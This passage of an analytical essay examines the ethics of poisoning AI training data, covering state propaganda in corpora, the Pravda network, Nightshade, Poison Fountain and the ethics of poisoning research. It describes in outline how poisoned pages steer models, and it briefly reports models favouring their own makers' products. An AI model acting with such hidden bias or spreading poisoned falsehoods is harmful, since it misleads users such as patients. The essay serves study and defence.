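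This is good evidence for every link up to repetition, but it comes from several models rather than one. The researchers could add articles to Llama 2's training data and measure the effect, but they could not do so with a commercial model. Other differences between Chinese and English text might also explain part of the gap between the languages. The researchers accept that no single piece of their evidence is decisive. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete the state-media phrases at substantially higher rates, so the effect probably persists. Waight and colleagues liken the process to data poisoning but believe that the influence so far has been unintentional.

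*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., October 2026) measured state media in the English and multilingual versions of FineWeb, whose pages have been published, crawled and kept after curation. State media supplied only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, but much more in some smaller languages, including 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. In English, the proportion of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, or from 33 to 82 percent using the 2022 classification of outlets. The paper attributes the latest jump to publishers, most of them independent, that blocked crawlers. Those publishers had every right to protect their work, but propaganda made up a larger share of what remained for developers to collect.

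### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network undisputedly published a vast number of articles in 2024, about 3.6 million, but their effect is disputed. The American Sunlight Project writes in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that its February 2025 report introduced the idea of "LLM grooming", the mass production of false stories to manipulate language models. The group had found the network's sites so awkward for people to use that they seemed intended for machines. A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. The network copies all its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

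The evidence of intent is better for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, a firm under Western sanctions. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's account of leaked papers from the agency. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plan gives little evidence of whether this worked.

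NewsGuard tested only the chatbots' answers, but Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), presents the test as a finding about training data. A group of European academics also objected, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

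In their own test in April 2025, the academics asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and in Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support a falsehood. Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The academics conclude that chatbots cite the network when asked about a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little. They describe their study as preliminary, and 13 questions in English on a single day cannot establish a general rate.

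The two explanations are largely compatible. Someone who invents an event will nearly always be the only source on it, because reputable newspapers don't report things that did not happen. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russia claimed to have captured. GDI found no mainstream coverage of the claim, which it regards as false. When asked about it, a model from the French company Mistral sometimes answered that Russia had taken the town and sometimes that there was no evidence of this. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, also argues that the academics' findings do not contradict NewsGuard's. Even if a data void explains why a chatbot picked up a falsehood, whoever published the falsehood is still responsible for it.

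Results probably vary between tests mostly because researchers ask different questions. GDI deliberately chose subjects with data voids, and both models it tested, from Mistral and Anthropic, repeated contested or false Kremlin claims in about 70 percent of answers. Mistral's model presented the claim as true in 48 percent of those cases and Anthropic's in 28 percent. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos in which five models gave 3,000 answers about the claims of one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims, and 52 percent directly rebutted them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and the chatbots mostly debunked them. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty.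 Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR tried 30 queries and the chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles.

These are mainly tests of retrieval. NPR's falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and by August a chatbot would have had to look most of them up. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieval by supplying models with state media articles about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted towards the claims of the country concerned. A deployer can partly address retrieval by blocking sites. When GDI excluded 191 known sites from one model's searches, the sites appeared in one of 34 matched answers instead of 30 of them. However, the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly fall (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The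 claims may have been available elsewhere, since the network copies other people's material.

Developers can also filter out poisoned material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed every domain under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network. They believed they were the first to filter for Russian state propaganda in this way. So 40,000 pages in Common Crawl may affect one model and not another, depending on whether the developer filters them out.

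The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots give people in the EU about 504,000 Russian-influenced answers a month. It multiplied the number of people in the EU who use chatbots for news by the share of news searches that concern Ukraine, the average number of questions per visit, and 18 percent, the rate at which Russian-influenced answers turned up in research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) presents that research, which examined chatbots that surface Russian state media. The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate conservative because it assumes one visit per person per month, but it also assumes that ordinary users get such answers as often as researchers who set out to test for them. The estimate does not measure how many people believed an answer or acted on it.

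### Blame and proof when a link is missing

None of these studies traces a deliberately poisoned page from publication to an injury. Waight and colleagues come closest with state media, but that material was probably not meant for models, and they did not study what users did afterwards. For protest tools, the evidence goes no further than one page in a finished corpus. For the Pravda network, there is evidence of crawling and, separately, of retrieval, but nobody has yet shown that its pages changed what a model learned.

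A missing link in the causal chain affects blame for the harm more than blame for the conduct. Suppose two people post the same false dose with the same intention, and a developer's filter happens to remove one of the pages. Only the person whose page got through can have injured a patient through the model, but the other still tried to, or at least took the same risk, and deserves no credit for the filter. Gaps in the evidence shouldn't reassure developers much either, because after the results for Poison Fountain's code they cannot reasonably assume that standard curation alone will break the chain.

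Proof is harder because the injured patient would have to show that the false pages were in the training corpus and that the chatbot would have given the right dose without them. The second point is difficult to show even with full access to the corpus. If the model needed a few hundred false documents to go wrong, and several people had each posted some, removing any one person's pages might have made no difference. An honest misprint that other sites copied could also have produced the same answer.

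The evidence is also scattered among the parties. The host knows who posted the pages and when. Common Crawl may show that a crawler copied them, but only the developer knows whether curation removed them. The clinic has the record of what the chatbot told the patient. If the developer has kept no copy of its corpus, the patient could not prove that the pages caused the overdose, even if the poisoner publicly admitted to writing them.

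## Arguments about what makes poisoning wrong

Posting the false drug dose in the clinic case was wrong on almost any moral view, but the reasons it was wrong do not all apply to every poisoner. Poisoning can harm users, deceive or manipulate them, spoil other people's work, or degrade a shared source of knowledge. An artist who cloaks her own pictures does not lie to the people who look at them, and a drug company that fills the web with accurate praise of its product may never injure a patient, so a defense against one of these charges may not answer the others.

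### Harm to people outside the dispute

The patient had no dispute with the poisoner and no say in what went into the training data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* says that when poison degrades a model's answers, it harms the user, the company that provides the model, and society. A protester may have a grievance against the company, but that does not justify harming the user.

In *Max evil MLsec, why should you care?*, the security practitioner sarajayneterp treats ethics in this field as a matter of risk, which depends on how bad the consequences are, how likely they are, and whom they affect. By this standard, poisoning a model to give a false drug dose is seriously wrong, because an overdose can cause permanent harm, patients do ask chatbots about medicines, and the victims are strangers. Making a model produce gibberish only after a phrase nobody types is much less serious.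 But a lie that is certain to do no damage would not be wrong by this standard, and many people would still object to being lied to.

### Deception and manipulation

The patient took the chatbot's answer for an honest report of what medicine knows. People seem to do this routinely. AI Central's *The Hidden Agenda* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has cited Anthropic research in which people accepted AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. The poisoner never spoke to the patient but could still deceive them, just as a person who switches the labels on two medicine bottles deceives whoever reads the labels next.

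Some poisoning deceives nobody in this way. If an artist uses Nightshade and a user later asks for a car and gets a cow, the user can see the error. The developer's staff may have mistaken the poisoned picture for an ordinary one, but if they took it without asking, it is doubtful that the artist owed them a warning. *Train in Vain* advises owners to post a notice and supply clean copies to people with permission to train. An owner who did this would mislead only those who ignored the notice.

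Manipulation differs from deception because it can work with true statements. On a common philosophical account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's ability to weigh reasons. Suppose a drug maker publishes hundreds of accurate pages about its product's benefits, under the names of patient groups it has invented, so that models will recommend the drug. Patients would allow for the company's interest if they saw the same message in an advertisement, but they can't when it comes from a chatbot, because the answer blends the company's pages with the rest of the model's training data.

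Flagging chatbot answers that may draw on state-controlled media would give users back information they need to judge those answers. Researchers who study state propaganda in AI models want companies to do this, according to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI*. Molly Roberts, who co-wrote the *Nature* study of Chinese state media, expects authoritarian governments to rely more on this kind of influence as they notice that it works. If a government wrote its articles for human readers but then kept publishing them to sway chatbot users, it would be manipulating those users even though the text had not changed.

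### Damage to other people's work

The poisoner also spoiled a product that the developer had paid to build and the clinic had put its name to. How much this matters depends on what the product was for. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, note that an organisation traditionally sees security as protection for its own assets, whereas in AI ethics guidelines it is something the organisation owes to the people its system affects. They cite a review of 84 such guidelines in which security was not among the eleven recurring values and came up mainly as a means of avoiding harm and protecting privacy. If security is only a means, breaching it is not wrong in itself. Corrupting a medical model takes protection away from patients, but corrupting a system that identifies strangers from photographs taken without permission may hurt only its operator.

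A developer has the strongest complaint about poisoning when the data's owner invited it to train on the data. *Train in Vain* advises against poisoning collaborative open-source projects by default, or datasets meant for unrestricted training. A contributor who did so would betray people who had accepted an open offer. A developer that took material against the owner's wishes has a much weaker complaint, although a university that trained on the same corpus in good faith may still have a fair one.

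### Damage to shared knowledge

In 1969 the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal document, "Doubt is our product." It only needed the research on cancer to look disputed, and did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah use this history in *Distributed Denial of Science* to explain why poisoned datasets might do damage beyond the errors they contain. False data can discredit genuine data, and honest scientists whose AI agents use the false version then publish conclusions drawn from it as independent findings. They call this epistemic harm, meaning harm to people's ability to know things.

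The false dose does similar damage on a small scale. Once people know that such pages exist, they have less reason to trust the pharmacist who posted the correct dose. The web was unreliable long before anyone tried to poison a model, but each new falsehood makes it a little worse. This most hurts people who cannot pay for a better source, such as a professional drug reference.

### Variations on the clinic case

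Suppose first that no patient ever asks about the drug. The poisoner still took a serious risk with strangers' health, as does someone whose false page a filter happens to remove. Nobody was deceived through the chatbot, but the poisoner tried to deceive people and may have succeeded with anyone who read the pages directly. The pages also remain online for others to copy, and developers must spend money to filter them out. So planting them was wrong even if nobody was hurt, though less seriously wrong than if someone had been, and the poisoner owes nobody compensation for an injury.

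Suppose that 5,000 people each post a false page, when a few hundred would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the patient would have been injured anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. He argued that each acts wrongly because of what they do together. This is a good reply to poisoners who know they are part of a campaign, but a weaker one to somebody who posts a single page unaware of the others. That person can still be blamed for lying.

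The number of people involved matters in a different way for manipulation. If thousands of people independently write what they sincerely believe about a drug, a model that repeats their views reflects public opinion, however lopsided. But a group that writes the same pages while pretending to be thousands of people manipulates everyone who relies on the model.

Finally, suppose every page is true. The poisoner describes real trials in which patients tolerated a high dose but omits that all of them were young and had healthy kidneys. An elderly patient takes that dose and is injured. The harm is just as bad, and the poisoner has still deceived the patient if the pages were meant to suggest that the dose was safe for everyone. The developer, however, can hardly object to accurate pages on the public web. The damage to shared knowledge is also less clear, since a collection of true reports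 can be one-sided and still have value. Apart from any injury, the main objections to true but misleading content are therefore deception and manipulation. These are also the hardest to prove, because they depend on what the poisoner meant readers to conclude.

### Curation and corruption

TildeOpen's developers removed sanctioned Russian websites from their training data so that the model would not learn state propaganda. The definition of data poisoning literally covers this, since it includes removing data. Yet hardly anyone would call it corruption, so something besides deliberate influence must distinguish poisoning from this kind of filtering.

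Developers who do not choose training data carefully will still give a model some political leaning. Rozado (2025) points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that inexpensive further training on politically skewed data can give a model left-leaning, moderate or right-leaning preferences. *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, a Tech Trenches blog post, describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT, and agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The post also describes a 2024 study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models trained on collections of true and false statements rated left-leaning political statements higher, even after the researchers had removed the openly political examples.

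Intent only partly distinguishes curating training data from corrupting it. Every curator intends to change what the model does, so the relevant intention would have to be an intention to mislead. That test would miss someone who sincerely believes that doctors prescribe too little of a drug, and who invents a dozen physicians and publishes a higher dose under their names to help patients.

The developer's consent explains why its own staff may delete pages from a corpus while an outsider may not secretly add them. But it doesn't settle what the developer may do, because a patient affected by the model has agreed to nothing and probably doesn't know that anyone selected the data. Whose interests the selection serves doesn't settle it either, since a bank's chatbot that recommends the bank's own accounts wrongs nobody who knows the chatbot is the bank's.

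Openness is the best test of whether poisoning is wrong. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could not survive being made public. TildeOpen's developers announced their filter, and it works just as well now that it is public. The zealot's invented physicians and the drug maker's invented patient groups would persuade nobody if people were told they were invented. A developer may still have to hide a filter's details from people who want to evade it, but it can say what the filter is for.

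The FTC took a similar position in a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026. According to AI Central, the statement treats a company as deceiving its users if it designs a model to put an undisclosed aim ahead of accuracy, whatever the motive. Ordinary mistakes do not count, and a company can avoid the charge by telling users clearly and persistently what it is doing, though a line in the terms of service would not be enough. This approach assumes that people agree on what accuracy requires, but they often do not. The FTC counts adjustments made to comply with state anti-discrimination law as a possible loss of accuracy, while a developer might think the same adjustments correct a skewed corpus.

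Openness is not enough to make poisoning acceptable. An artist can announce that all her pictures are cloaked, and the announcement may even make the cloaking a better deterrent, so she easily passes Kant's publicity test. But she may still damage a model that strangers use. Similarly, a developer who openly trained a medical chatbot on quack remedies would still endanger patients.

### Owners and insiders who steer their own models

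In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of nonwhite people in Nazi uniforms for users who had asked for a German soldier in 1943. Public's *Anti-Religious “Effective Altruism” Behind AI’s Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias*, an article with an obvious slant, reports that Google had set up the system to add wording about diversity to users' requests. The steering came from added instructions rather than poisoned data, but it raises the same question about covert influence, because the system changed users' requests without telling them. The practice would have worked just as well if Google had announced it, so the company's fault was a lack of candour, which is less serious than running a scheme that depends on secrecy.

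The evidence about xAI's Grok is more circumstantial. The *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots, and Grok gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. On trans rights, though, it took only the right-leaning side, which matched the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* infers that someone intervened deliberately. That is plausible, but a match on one topic does not prove it. If someone did intervene, the secrecy would matter more than the politics, since Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking". Gab, a right-wing social media platform, openly says that it built its chatbot Arya on Christian values and conservative principles. (In the same test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, so an announced slant may not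 be the one users get.)

A model can develop a commercial bias without anyone deliberately introducing it. Tech Trenches describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated job candidates, security tools and medical chatbots, and favoured the options connected with their own companies. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to a competitor, it favoured the competitor instead. This probably would not happen if a developer had secretly trained the model to promote its own products. But a clinic that asked such a model which medical chatbot to buy would still get biased advice, and a developer who knows about the bias and says nothing is taking advantage of it.

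Suppose the developer in the clinic case had secretly weighted the training data towards a business partner's drug. It would have manipulated the patients and misled the clinic, even though nobody could accuse it of sabotaging its own model. It could also do this far more effectively than an outsider, because nobody would filter its additions. An employee who did the same without permission would have wronged the developer as well. The FTC's statement lists employees' political agendas among the motives that make no difference to whether users were deceived.

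### Political readings of attack and defence

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that security researchers' usual talk of attackers and defenders hides a political choice. They quote a 2019 announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be doing the deceiving. A facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Better defences stop both from evading it, so researchers who strengthen such a system for a police state help that state suppress dissent.

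The paper illustrates this with an imagined arms race. Protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the software, and the state obtains a tool that defeats the clothing. They try specially printed glasses, and the state switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. The story is meant as a warning to defenders, but it should worry the protesters too, since each act of resistance leads to more intrusive surveillance. The paper recommends that companies refuse to strengthen systems for clients who would use them to violate human rights.

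The paper defends attacks that let people avoid recognition, find out whether a photograph was in a training set, or work out how a credit model makes decisions. None of these is data poisoning, and they all leave the model unchanged for everyone else. Poisoning a shared model changes it for other users too. If a police force and a clinic use the same language model, a protester who corrupts it because of the police also corrupts it for the patients. The argument from oppression therefore works best for a system with a single, objectionable purpose. It also depends on who runs the system. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that confusing cameras operated by a legitimate authority under democratic control could count as malicious, although a person who only wants to avoid being tracked can claim a right to privacy.

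A follow-up paper, *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), looked at how researchers in the field describe their own work. Of 91 relevant papers at a leading AI conference in 2020, 88 included a statement about the work's effects on society. In 62 of these statements, the researchers treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. They described attackers as bad and defenders as good in 38, and rejected that view in only 8. The conference required these statements, and 58 of them mostly repeated their own paper's conclusions, so they are a rough guide to what the researchers value.

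In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Kapur and colleagues (2025) developed a way to train image models on protected pictures and acknowledged that people could use it to copy artists' styles. They defend the work on the grounds that, because their method is simple, it exposes how weak the existing protections are and why artists need better ones. That is a reasonable defence if better protections follow, but in the meantime the method benefits people who want to copy the pictures.

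In *Ethics of Adversarial Machine Learning and Data Poisoning* (2023), Adomaitis and Oak defend some poisoning on grounds of privacy. Schöttner's student presentation, *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (2026), quotes two of the article's main claims. The first is that the right to privacy includes a right to change one's mind, so someone who once posted photographs freely may later object to what companies do with them. The second is that people who poison data to protect their privacy are often responding to earlier misuse. Adomaitis and Oak weigh these claims against the collateral damage to other people and conclude that privacy can justify poisoning in the case of facial recognition but not in medicine.

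Their contrast applies well to the clinic case. A person who falsified their own medical records to keep them from a technology company would have a real privacy interest, but could distort a model that helps decide other people's treatment. Schöttner mentions the order in which patients receive surgery or organ transplants. The poisoner who posted a false dose has no such interest, since a drug's safe dose is not anyone's private information. The argument from earlier misuse is also limited, because a company's misuse may justify resisting that company, but the patient has misused nothing. This leaves open whether self-defence or civil disobedience can excuse more.

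### Research that poisons on purpose

Researchers who poison data to study the danger face the same objections as other poisoners, but they have not always discussed these objections. Only five of the 88 statements from the 2020 conference considered the ethics of conducting the research. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) found no discussion of ethics in 41 of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. Researchers who proposed defences were especially likely to say their work carried no risk, although one team noted that attackers could study a defence to get round it.

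The first precaution is to keep the false data away from the public. In their July 2026 study of research agents, Gyevnár and colleagues uploaded altered datasets to GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, but kept them in private repositories, where no outside scientist could download a false dataset about policing or immigration and believe it. They gave the agents a search tool that made these repositories look public. This made the study somewhat less realistic, and they acknowledge that the tool might have affected how often the agents found the planted data.

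Consent is harder to judge. According to Lent and colleagues, security researchers are expected to get permission before testing systems that run on other people's computers, but usually not before testing software on their own. The agent study falls between the two, because the team attacked agents it ran itself but stored the poisoned files on the platforms' servers. The researchers also opened accounts under pseudonyms, so that the agents would not trust the data more because they recognised the researchers' names. The researchers do not mention asking the platforms for permission in their remarks on ethics. They probably could have asked without spoiling the experiment, since they were testing the agents and not the platforms' staff. The platforms suffered little harm, but they were still entitled to decide whether to host the files.

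After the experiment, researchers have to decide what to disclose and to whom. Computer security researchers normally practice coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker of a product about a flaw and allow time to fix it before publishing. Lent and colleagues examined 80 papers and found no declaration of coordinated disclosure in any of them, partly because many of the researchers had attacked old models or models they had trained themselves. With poisoned data, there may also be no single company that can fix the problem. But researchers can still look for people to warn, as Carlini and colleagues did with the maintainers of the image datasets.

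Gyevnár and colleagues published their prompts and the audit that protected the agents, but put the poisoned datasets and the code that produced them behind a password. They described the false narratives only in outline. Other researchers can use the defence immediately but have to ask for the material that would help an attacker. This makes the results harder to check, but the delay seems a minor drawback given that the files contain ready-made falsehoods about race and immigration.

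Lent and colleagues also describe a dilemma from the security literature, in which researchers find a dangerous flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair because its manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients would respect their right to know, but keeping quiet would spare them a fear they can do nothing about. A researcher who found a false dose in an abandoned medical chatbot would have an easier decision, because patients can stop using a chatbot.

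## Arguments for poisoning as self-protection or protest, and the objections

People who defend data poisoning often conflate three claims. The first is that an artist may do what she likes with her own pictures. The second is that the public needs leverage over companies whose products depend on its data, and can get it by spoiling that data. The third and boldest is that AI is so dangerous that damaging it protects everyone. These claims need separate treatment, because a good defence of the artist does not justify the actions of an engineer who has no pictures to protect and wants the models to fail.

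### Altering one's own pictures

Nobody owes a company usable training data. An illustrator could take her pictures offline, blur them or watermark them, and a company that had hoped to train on them would have no grounds for complaint. Cloaking seems similar, because she changes only her own pictures, visitors see almost the same image, and the change has no effect until somebody trains on it without asking.

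This argument works well for some tools. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police created Silverer, which lets people alter their own photographs so that nobody can use them in deepfakes, according to an article by three Monash academics that Stuff republished from The Conversation. A police force would be unlikely to help build such a tool if altering one's own pictures were a kind of sabotage. Glaze, when it works, likewise harms only the person trying to copy the artist's style.

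Nightshade is different because it damages a model that other people use. An office worker whose lunches keep disappearing from the fridge is entitled to lock the lunchbox. If the worker puts a laxative in the sandwich instead, owning the sandwich is a poor excuse, and a worse one if the thief usually shares the food. An artist who uses Nightshade can't say that her pictures harm only those who take them, because the company's customers get a cow when they ask for a car.

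Nightshade also protects artists indirectly, by damaging models trained on their pictures in the hope that companies will stop taking the pictures or start paying for them. It does not prevent copying. This deterrence probably depends on large numbers of artists using the tool. Zhang and colleagues note that people downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release. An artist who uses Nightshade is therefore usually taking part in a campaign of pressure, and self-protection alone does not justify that.

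Self-protection also does not justify cloaking pictures that the artist no longer controls. If an illustrator has sold drawings to a publisher that plans to license them for training, cloaking them would cheat the publisher.

### Bargaining with data

Companies that train models depend on data from people who write, draw, review and click. Some researchers call the power this gives the public data leverage. People can withhold or delete their data in a data strike, give it to a competitor, or poison it. A strike needs many people, because the withdrawal of a few thousand contributors has almost no effect on a model trained on billions of examples. Poisoning appeals to small groups because a few hundred bad documents may do more damage than a few million missing ones.

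But a data striker stops giving something that the company had no right to, and usually suffers some of the harm, for instance through worse recommendations. A poisoner supplies something false, and most of the harm falls on other users. Defenders can answer that ordinary strikes hurt bystanders too. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism. But an ambulance union tells the public that it is on strike, so people can make other arrangements, whereas nobody tells the patient in the clinic case that the chatbot has learned a false dose.

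Bargaining also requires a demand and some way to stop once the other side agrees. Workers can end a strike by going back to work, but nobody can recall a poisoned page once companies have copied it. About the only thing the group can still offer is a list of what it altered. A group that wanted to bargain would therefore keep such a list, say that it had one, and hand it over when the company settled. An anonymous poisoner who makes no demand and keeps no record isn't bargaining.

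Anyone with the skill can poison training data. Programmers and machine-learning researchers are better placed to do so than most illustrators or drivers, and a hate group could use the same technique and also call it empowerment.

A related defence comes from Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher whose account of accountability was discussed with the clinic case. In *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* they describe obfuscation, in which people produce misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse whoever is watching them or to make the good data harder to pick out. They argue that refusing to hand over data is impractical because so many necessary transactions require it. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of their later book in Issues in Science and Technology, they borrow the phrase "weapons of the weak" from the political scientist James C.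 Scott, who studied small acts of defiance by Malaysian peasants.

Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation only under certain conditions. As Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, summarizes them, it suits people who cannot opt out, face a much more powerful party, do not know what that party will do with the information, and have neither trust nor safeguards to rely on. Brunton and Nissenbaum also address four objections to obfuscation, which are dishonesty, waste, free riding and the pollution of data, and they concede that it is lying. *Remain in light*, a review in Radical Philosophy, says they mainly want this part of the book to give practitioners ready answers to the charge of antisocial behaviour. A review in Issues in Science and Technology argues that they overstate the need for obfuscation and understate its drawbacks. According to *Privacy's Trust Gap*, from the Yale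 Law Journal, obfuscation can offer at most a second-best kind of privacy, and good rules on how companies handle data would protect people better.

Even if Brunton and Nissenbaum are right, their argument covers only some data poisoning. TrackMeNot, one of the tools they discuss, hides a person's real web searches among decoys. This gives the search company a false profile of that person, who has some claim to decide what the company knows about them. Nobody has a similar claim to decide what a model learns about a drug's safe dose. Cloaked pictures are an intermediate case, because the artist made the picture but the model learns something false about what a car looks like.

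### Sabotage to stop AI

Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers, went public in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The website claims that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and now one of the field's best-known critics, agrees about the threat. An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. According to the insider, the technology has already spread worldwide, nobody can stop its advance, and weapons are the only option left.

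The insider's reason for giving up on regulation counts against poisoning too. Newly poisoned pages can affect only future models, and the models people have already downloaded will keep working as before. Large companies can fall back on their old copies of the web, so university groups and small firms that rely on fresh public crawls would probably suffer first.

Also, damaging a model does not necessarily make it safe. People who fear for humanity's survival mostly fear very capable systems that nobody can control. Training on faulty code might make a model less capable, or it might leave the model just as capable but less predictable. Either way, a hospital that used the model's code would be worse off.

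The best reply is that poisoning only has to slow the industry down. Companies that spend money on cleaning data have less to spend on stronger models, and a delay would give governments time to act. However, this reply relies on regulation, which the insider had dismissed. It also depends on how much delay a campaign could cause, and Landymore notes that nobody knew how many website owners would join or how easily companies would filter out the poisoned material.

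### The civil disobedience defence

Tanner and colleagues at Monash made a broader political case for data poisoning in April 2026. They place it in a history of protest that includes Rosa Parks, whose refusal to sit at the back of an Alabama bus led to a 13-month boycott, and workers who broke farm machinery or put salt in hotel sugar bowls. They argue that if AI companies, with the state's approval, damage people's rights to privacy, copyright, secure work or safety, then poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience. They quote the political philosopher John Rawls, who described civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* as one of the "stabilizing devices" of a constitutional system.

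But Rawls was talking about something quite narrow. He defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious act against the law, usually with the aim of changing a law or government policy. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences. He thinks it justified when the injustice is clear and serious, when normal political appeals have failed, and when dissent from many groups at once would not overwhelm the system. He adds that some allowance has to be made for injury to innocent third parties, though he does not say how much. (If cloaking one's own pictures breaks no law, it is not civil disobedience at all and doesn't need this defence.)

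Most poisoning fails Rawls's requirement that civil disobedience be public. He wants openness and fair notice because he sees civil disobedience as a way to address the majority's sense of justice. A page that announced it was false would inform the public, but a careful developer would leave it out of the training data. An artist who tells everyone that she cloaks her work comes much closer to meeting the requirement. Poison Fountain meets it only in part, because it announced its purpose but the insider who explained it to the press stayed anonymous.

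An anonymous poisoner can't accept the penalty either. For Rawls, accepting it shows that the protester is sincere and still respects the law as a whole. A poisoner who came forward could also tell the developer which pages to remove and answer to the injured patient, which would close the accountability gap in the clinic case.

Poisoning involves no physical force, but Rawls objects to violence because it is likely to injure people. By that standard, it is wrong to poison a model so that it gives a false drug dose, but acceptable to poison an image generator so that it draws a cow instead of a car.

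Rawls also says that civil disobedience can't rest solely on self-interest or the interest of a group. An illustrator who wants to save her income can still pass this test if she sincerely appeals to a principle that would protect other people too, such as that companies should ask before using someone's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Parks and Gandhi belonged to the groups whose rights they fought for, and some theorists stress that oppressed people have a lot to gain from their own struggles.

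Rawls treats civil disobedience as a last resort, but he doesn't require protesters to exhaust every legal option, since they can always make one more speech. He asks only whether past efforts have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. It is hard to claim that the majority is either about AI while copyright suits are in progress and many groups are campaigning for strict regulation.

Rawls would probably also have objected to the kind of injustice involved. He reserves civil disobedience mainly for violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, such as denying a minority the vote, because everyone can recognise them. He leaves economic questions to ordinary politics because reasonable people disagree about the facts. Mass unemployment, one of the harms that Tanner and colleagues hope to prevent, is an economic harm and has only been forecast. Critics find Rawls's limit arbitrary.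 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Robert Goodin's defence of protest over climate policy, and other scholars who accept banks, laboratories and private universities as targets. If those scholars are right, protesters may target an AI company instead of the government.

Rawls's worry about too many groups dissenting at once applies especially to poisoning. Artists, opponents of AI, nationalists and religious movements can sincerely believe that companies or governments have wronged them. If each poisoned the same web pages, nobody could rely on models trained on them, and people would have less reason to trust the pages. Rawls thinks an injured minority is tempted to overrate its own claims, so it should usually presume that other groups' claims are just as strong. A poisoner who follows this advice has to ask whether they would accept the same tactic from people they despise.

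### Covert and uncivil disobedience

Many philosophers think Rawls demands too much. Ronald Dworkin objected that protesters who give advance warning let the authorities stop them. Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman hold that a covert act can still be civil if the person claims responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents on US National Security Agency surveillance. A poisoner could likewise publish a list of altered pages after a model's release. But Snowden did not have to mislead the public to make his point, and the patient might already have taken the dose by the time the list appeared.

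Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, observes in her contribution to *Protest and Dissent* that sympathisers either play down the awkward features of a protest or stretch the definition of civil disobedience to fit, and the debate gets stuck on classification. She would rather call such acts uncivil and ask directly whether they are justified. A review of her book *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares people who secretly help migrants with those who helped runaway slaves to escape. Both have to hide what they do. Northeastern University's summary of the book counts hacktivism and sabotage among the acts that can be justified, but adds that principle alone does not justify breaking the law. Rawls also allows for some covert resistance, calling secret violations of a fugitive slave law conscientious evasion, and he accepts that militant action,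 whose supporters may try to escape punishment, is sometimes right.

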